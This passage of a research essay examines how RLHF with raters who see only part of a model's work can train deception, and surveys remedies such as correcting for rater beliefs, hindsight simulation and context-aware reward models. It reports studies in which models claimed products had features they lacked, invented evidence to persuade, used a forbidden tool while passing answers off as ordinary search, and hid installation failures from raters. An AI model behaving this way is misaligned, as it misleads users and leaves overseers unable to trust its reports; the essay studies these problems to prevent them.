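Wen and colleagues describe their training as standard practice, but other researchers who later examined the code found that the models' inputs lacked much of the necessary information. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, although the passages average about 5,000, so it could not know the answer to most questions. Both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so rewards could depend on how good an argument sounded but not on whether it matched the text. The code also truncated about 30% of the programming problems.

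The critics re-ran the training with the general reward model and found that the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they put the restrictions back, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or its reasoning may therefore explain part of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human ratings, and they re-ran only one of the three set-ups.

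The original team replied that many companies also cut off long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long article. This is only partly convincing, because their own raters had the passage and three minutes to search it. The reward model therefore had much less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The paper also doesn't mention either restriction.

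The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a well-built RLHF system misleads people. But it is good evidence that when information is more severely limited, so that the model can't determine the answer and the reward model can't check it, training can produce arguments that mislead even people who have the passage in front of them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant, which is closer to the installation example. The assistant had a table of each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. Customers asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied the table's entry for that feature on the cheapest product. They compared a small Llama model before and after RLHF that rewarded it for satisfying users.

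| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features, and its answers changed less than its claims to customers did. So the model seems to have kept much of its information about the products but stopped giving it to customers. This is what deceptive inflation would look like in a language model, although the experiment didn't measure what customers believed. A customer would discover the truth after buying the product, and *RLHS* (2025) treats feedback that raters give before they know the outcome as a separate problem.

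In late 2026, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's beliefs. In games based on the Old Bailey test set, models trained with a stubborn listener went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. At that point, they used false information in nearly 100% of cases, compared with 73% for models trained with a neutral listener. These results show how quickly a model can learn to invent evidence, but they don't show what happens when a project asks raters to judge accuracy, because the reward was for persuasion itself.

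In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers to search questions. They then trained the models with an automatic reward that checked only the final result. The models used the tool for less than 1% of questions before training and for nearly all of them afterwards. They presented the answer as the result of an ordinary web search in only 5% to 15% of cases, probably because the reward did not depend on how they had found it.

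The figures Li and colleagues report don't support their claim that training pushed deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks. In a role-playing task, where the model could conceal its mistakes or motives from a user, the rate fell from 69% to 31% for the largest model and changed much less for the other two. A partial view makes deception possible, but whether training increases it also depends on what the reward favours in that task.

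None of these experiments compared two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned on feedback from raters who saw all of its work and the other on feedback from raters who saw only part, so it is hard to tell how much of the misleading behaviour comes from the partial view and how much from other flaws in the reward.

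## How can fine-tuning take account of what the raters saw?

Developers can correct for what raters believed, show raters more information, or give the reward model the circumstances in which a preference applies. Most of these remedies still need some feedback from people who can see what other raters miss.

### Correcting for what raters believed

In the installation example, a rater who sees an empty log assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure. If the developers know *p*, they can work out which real values would have produced the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues do this by building the raters' beliefs into the reward model's training. The reward model gives a value to everything the model might have done. Training uses the raters' beliefs to convert those values into apparent values, and adjusts the reward model until the apparent values match the raters' choices.

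Even perfect knowledge of the beliefs leaves some values undetermined. With *p* = 0.2, raters value an empty log at −0.6, so their feedback establishes only that

0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.8 × (value of doing nothing) = −0.6

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The first row below has the true ones.

| Hidden failure | Doing nothing | Average value if the model hides failures | Average value if it reports them |
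|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | −0.75 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | −2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

If training settles on the second or third row, the model will learn to hide its failures, even though the developers were right about what the raters believed.

Lang and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 5.2) that, apart from a constant added to every value, two sets of values lead to the same choices exactly when their difference averages to zero, under the raters' beliefs, for every view a rater could get. The first and third rows differ by 8 for a hidden failure and by −2 for doing nothing, so their average difference is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. They also assume that the value of a piece of work is the sum of rewards for its steps, which rules out some of these differences. In their second task, where the ordinary log shows nothing after a success, this assumption is enough to determine every value.

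Accounting for what the raters saw isn't enough in the paper's version of the installation task. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed its error messages, so the raters' feedback determines only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward model could give a very high value to success with suppressed messages and still fit every choice the raters made.

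A second information condition can settle the matter. Suppose the developers take some cases in which the model did nothing and show raters the full list of commands. By comparing these cases with visible successes, raters reveal that doing nothing is worth 0. The value of a hidden failure must then be

(−0.6 − 0.8 × 0) / 0.2 = −3

The developers could instead produce some hidden failures on purpose and show them to raters. If raters value them at −3, doing nothing must be worth (−0.6 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.8 = 0. This method is safer here, because an error of 0.1 in the value of the empty log becomes an error of 0.5 in the first calculation but only 0.125 in the second. If the developers do both, they no longer need to know *p* and can use the results to check it.

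If nobody can reveal the hidden part, Lang and colleagues suggest looking for methods that act conservatively when several sets of values fit. Reporting failures is worth 2.5 in every row of the table, while hiding them could be worth as little as 1.5, so a cautious developer would choose reporting.

### How well does the correction work?

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings, two for each task.

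| Task | Raters' belief about an empty log | Ordinary RLHF learned to | Corrected RLHF learned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| First | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Install and show errors | Skip the installation |
| Second | 90% chance of a success | Skip the installation | Install with the short log |
| Second | 10% chance of a success | Install with the long log | Install with the short log |

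The correction found the best policy in every setting except the first, while ordinary RLHF never found it. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, feedback leaves some values undetermined in both settings of the first task. The correction was reliable only in the second task, where feedback determines all the values.

These conditions were also very favourable. The reward model was trained on the exact probabilities of the simulated rater's choices, so there was no sampling error, and it was given the rater's exact beliefs.

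In practice, developers would know the raters' beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would fully determine the values. The error in the inferred values is at most the error in the beliefs multiplied by the size of the true values and by a factor that can be large when the feedback only just determines the values.

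In the installation example, reporting happens to look better than hiding even if the developers overestimate *p* by a lot or underestimate it by any amount. Once they know that doing nothing is worth 0, they infer that a hidden failure is worth −0.6 / *p*. Hiding looks better than reporting only if this is above −1, which would require them to assume that *p* is more than 0.6 when it is really 0.2. If they underestimate *p*, a hidden failure looks even worse than it is.

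Finding out what raters believe may be the harder problem. If developers know only that raters value an empty log at −0.6 and doing nothing at 0, they can't tell whether raters think an empty log means a 20% chance of losing 3 or a 60% chance of losing 1. They need separate evidence about raters' beliefs, which differ from person to person. For complex systems, Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter to them.

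Developers could also try to make raters' beliefs about the system accurate. Dandekar and colleagues, whose introductory videos changed how cautious people wanted a car to be, use a version of the logistic formula in which a rater scores each action by how well things would go if the system, as the rater imagines it, took over afterwards. They prove a bound on how much mistaken beliefs can harm the trained policy. The ideal beliefs in that proof depend on what training can achieve, and Dandekar and colleagues don't propose estimating them in practice.

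The developers could tell raters how often empty logs had hidden a failure. If the true figure were 50%, raters who believed it would favour honest reporting. But once the model stopped hiding failures, the figure would fall, and raters who learned this would trust empty logs enough to reward hiding again. The developers would have to keep measuring the figure, which would still mean checking a sample of empty logs for hidden failures.

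### Changing what the reward model reads

A much simpler option is to give the reward model only what the rater saw. That input contains everything in the model's work that could have affected the label, so the reward model can predict raters' choices without modeling their beliefs. With limited data, this may also keep it from learning accidental patterns in the part the rater didn't see.

It doesn't remove the reward for hiding failures, though. The reward model would still give every empty log −0.6 and every reported failure −1. With enough data, a reward model that takes the full record as input would give the same scores.

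The reward model also needs all the information that the rater used. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model limited to the current observation cannot tell apart situations with different histories. If a rater read a whole conversation but the reward model got only the last message, it would have to give a polite "done" the same score whether the language model had completed the task or abandoned it. The proposed remedy is to give the reward model estimates of the hidden situation, but how much they help depends on their accuracy and on the available preference data. The learning system produces these estimates itself, so they may differ from what the rater believed.

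Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, keep the full record and try to separate what raters value from what they believe. In one of their examples, from an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, some raters thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers knew about this mistake, they could infer that the raters valued grasping, and could reward real grasps from then on.

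Their model describes each piece of work by a list of features, each with a strength. The real value is the sum of the true strengths multiplied by the weights that the rater puts on those features. The rater's feedback is the same sum with the strengths that the rater *believes* are present:

real value = Σ (true strength × weight)

feedback = Σ (believed strength × weight)

The developers solve the second equation for the weights and put them into the first. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4. The only weights that fit these ratings are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. With these weights, the developers can predict how much she would like other stories.

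In another example, the rater misses a security flaw in a program. Suppose the rater values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −5. The rater gives the program 2 because it seems to work, but its real value is −3. If the rater never notices a flaw in any program, the feedback contains no information about the weight of flaws, and even a reward model that gives flaws a positive weight would fit the feedback. But if the rater notices the flaw in one other working program and gives it −3, the developers can infer the weight of −5. They can then give the first program −3 as well, although the rater never noticed its flaw.

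This requires developers to list the features that matter, measure their true strengths, and know what the rater believed about each. In their main analysis, Lang and Forré also assume that raters can report exact scores. They cover pairwise choices in an appendix.

They relax one of these requirements by showing that the belief model doesn't have to be exactly right. A different model will do if it can represent every combination of real values and feedback that the true one can, and if the feedback determines all the real values under it. A more flexible model is more likely to meet the first condition but may fail the second. In a small example, raters watch a hand press a button on a two-by-two grid but see it only from one side. The feedback determines the real values only if the developers assume that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't change its value.

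For practical use, Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to supply both the features and the estimates of what raters believe. They call the proposal preliminary and hope others will test it. One test would use programs with known flaws, some of which raters miss, and check whether the inferred weights give the right scores to the programs whose flaws were missed.

### Showing raters the outcome first

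Developers can avoid modelling beliefs by letting raters see how things turned out. A customer who likes a shopping assistant's advice may change their mind when the television arrives without the 8K screen the assistant promised. *RLHS* introduces a training method based on this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated user talks to an assistant and makes a choice, a second model simulates what happens next, and the rater gives feedback after seeing the result.

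In the installation example, trying to start the program would show that it wasn't installed. The rater would no longer have to guess and would give a hidden failure about −3 instead of −0.6, so the feedback would favour reporting the failure.

The simulator must not rely on the assistant's account of what happened, or the assistant could improve its score by misleading the simulator too. An independent simulator's mistakes do less harm, because the assistant can't influence them through what it tells the user.

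The experiments covered advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. As in the earlier shopping experiment, only the assistant could see each option's features. Llama models with seven and eight billion parameters played the assistant, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually played both the rater and the simulator. The researchers collected 11,000 preferences for each task. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing, −1 if the chosen option lacked what the user needed, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid.

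Training the assistant on immediate feedback in the shopping task raised users' satisfaction but lowered true utility to below zero. Training it on simulated outcomes raised both satisfaction and true utility. Training on the shopping task also affected results on other tests. The average score on one set of hallucination tests was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes.

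The researchers then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios with help from one of two trained assistants. Participants rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
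| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Based on the first rating alone, the two assistants would have seemed equally good. The study is convincing evidence that the second assistant gave better shopping advice, but weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied the training preferences. Participants also chose from a few set questions and saw answers the researchers had generated in advance.

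The method suits shopping well because a single fact settles whether the purchase was a mistake. Seeing the outcome helps less when a hidden problem hasn't caused trouble yet. A program with a security flaw can run perfectly for months, so a rater who sees it run may trust it even more. *RLHS* acknowledges that long chains of causes and effects would need more elaborate simulations.

### Teaching raters how to choose

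Developers can also keep the learning method unchanged and try to get raters to label in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a van crosses a grid. The player loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short paths.

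There are at least two sensible ways to compare them. A rater could prefer the path that has earned more points so far, as most RLHF methods assume. Or a rater could prefer the path with the better decisions, which in this game means the higher final score still possible. A van that turns away from its destination to collect a coin may win on the first rule and lose on the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other:

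* They displayed the relevant score beside each path.
* They taught participants the rule and gave them practice with feedback.
* They changed only the question, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows the share of choices that fit the intended rule, first for the control group and then for the intervention group.

| Intervention | Points so far | Better decisions |
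|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Rule taught | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Rule taught, then a new game | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| Question changed | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

Displaying the score and teaching the rule both had large effects. But no ordinary project can display the score, because it depends on the values that the project is trying to learn. The effect of teaching the first rule carried over to a new game with different scoring, but the effect of teaching the second did not. Participants taught the second rule found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out the score, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that these participants were tired. The control group already followed the second rule fairly often, so there was also less room for improvement. Each group had only nine or ten people, except when the score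 was displayed.

A new question is very easy to add, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to make people consider where the van would end up. It significantly moved their choices towards the better-decisions rule instead.

These interventions may measure people's values better, or may push people towards answers that suit the algorithm. In the experiment, everyone had learned the same scoring system, so the researchers knew what the reward model should recover. Teaching people to judge decisions helped the model recover values that produced near-optimal driving. Teaching them to count the points scored so far made their choices more consistent with that rule, but the values learned from those choices worked comparatively badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is because choices made under that rule don't determine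 the values well enough.

Participants taught to judge decisions also agreed with their rule more than those taught to count points did, averaging 6.3 and 4.2 on a scale where 7 meant that they always agreed. Teaching raters a rule seems a reasonable way to clarify an ambiguous question when they accept the rule. When they often disagree with it, their choices reflect the rule more than what they want. People running a real project can't compare the results with known values, so they should at least ask their raters whether they accept the rule.

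This remedy doesn't show raters a suppressed error message, no matter how well they follow the rule. It is more useful for long tasks, where a rater might judge either the progress so far or the quality of each step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two rules are nearly the same for a single chatbot answer.

They also suggest deliberately collecting preferences under both rules. Raters counting points would prefer winning a lottery to losing it, while raters judging decisions would treat buying the ticket as a mistake. A learning method could use both facts if each preference were labeled with the rule the rater had followed.

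### Telling the reward model the context

Raters often have to guess what the user wanted. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the user is a doctor. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) write down the missing context and give it to the reward model along with the prompt and the answer.

They split the reward model's error into two parts. Let *d*<sub>*c*</sub> be the true gap in value between two answers in context *c*, let P(*c*) be the probability of that context, and mark the model's estimates with a hat. The error in the overall gap is then at most

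Σ<sub>*c*</sub> P(*c*) |*d*<sub>*c*</sub> − *d̂*<sub>*c*</sub>| + Σ<sub>*c*</sub> |*d̂*<sub>*c*</sub>| |P(*c*) − P̂(*c*)|

The first part comes from misjudging the answers in a known context, and the second from misjudging which context applies. Suppose doctors and patients are equally likely to ask a question. The technical answer is better by 2 for doctors and worse by 1 for patients. The reward model estimates these gaps at 1.8 and −1.1, but it gives doctors a weight of 70% instead of 50%. The first part of the error is then 0.15 and the second is 0.58. Recording who asked would remove the second part.

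This helps only if the reward model uses the context. To test that, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair had the same prompt and the same two answers, but their contexts favoured different answers, so accuracy without the context could not exceed 50%. In a small check, people who saw the context agreed with the intended preference at least 95% of the time. The table gives models' accuracy with three kinds of context: a short criterion, a description of the user's situation, and, on a separate dataset, a general instruction to the chatbot.

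| Model | Criterion | Situation | Separate dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after training on context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The training examples came from the same source as the tests in the first two columns, so the last column is the fairest comparison. The small model gained about 11 points there and did better than both larger models.

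A harder test showed that models can fail to follow context that conflicts with their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary conversations in which people had already chosen the better answer, and instructed the models to give bad answers higher scores. A model that followed this instruction would almost never score the chosen answer higher. The original Mistral model still did so 65% of the time, the version trained on context 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo 39%.

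Developers don't have to write a new context for every prompt. In a test with five invented users, the trained model predicted 53% of a user's preferences on average when it had no information about the user. Accuracy rose to 64% when the model had a profile that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from two of the user's earlier choices, and to 76% when the profile was based on 32 choices. With the user's true profile, accuracy was 80%.

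The context could also be a note of what the rater saw, like the condition code described earlier for classifiers. Suppose a random tenth of raters see every command in the installation task and the rest see only the log. A reward model given the full record and this note could learn to score a hidden failure −3 under "all commands shown" and −0.6 under "log only". The developers would then fine-tune the assistant on the scores for "all commands shown". Before relying on those scores, they should check that changing the note changes the score of a hidden failure, since Pitis and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model may not use the note.

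### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main extra cost | What the experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for beliefs | Evidence about raters' beliefs, and some labels with the hidden part shown | Simulated raters and tasks of a few steps |
| Modelling believed features | A list of features, with their true and believed strengths | Worked examples |
| Showing outcomes | A real or simulated outcome for every comparison | Language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters |
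| Teaching a rule | Training time for each rater | People judging paths in grid games |
| Changing the question | Almost nothing, apart from a pilot | People judging paths in grid games |
| Stating the context | A recorded or inferred context for each prompt or user | A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and tests of models up to GPT-4 Turbo |

Only the last remedy was tested on models that were among the largest of their time, and Pitis and colleagues tested them as judges without fine-tuning them. By late 2026, those models were far behind the best ones. Companies already give chatbots context through system prompts, standing instructions placed before the conversation, so the format is familiar, but we can't tell from this whether their reward models use such context well.

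For the installation task, I would not start with a belief model, because showing raters the full list of commands takes little effort and a program can check whether the software starts. If the list is too long to read every time, raters can study it for a random sample of cases, and we can mark those cases for the reward model.

Belief correction becomes more attractive when checking the work is impractical, but developers then also have the least evidence about whether their model of the raters' beliefs is right. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of asking the AI model what it did. Reliable answers would easily reveal what the raters couldn't see, but a model that has learned to hide failures from raters may also hide them when asked.
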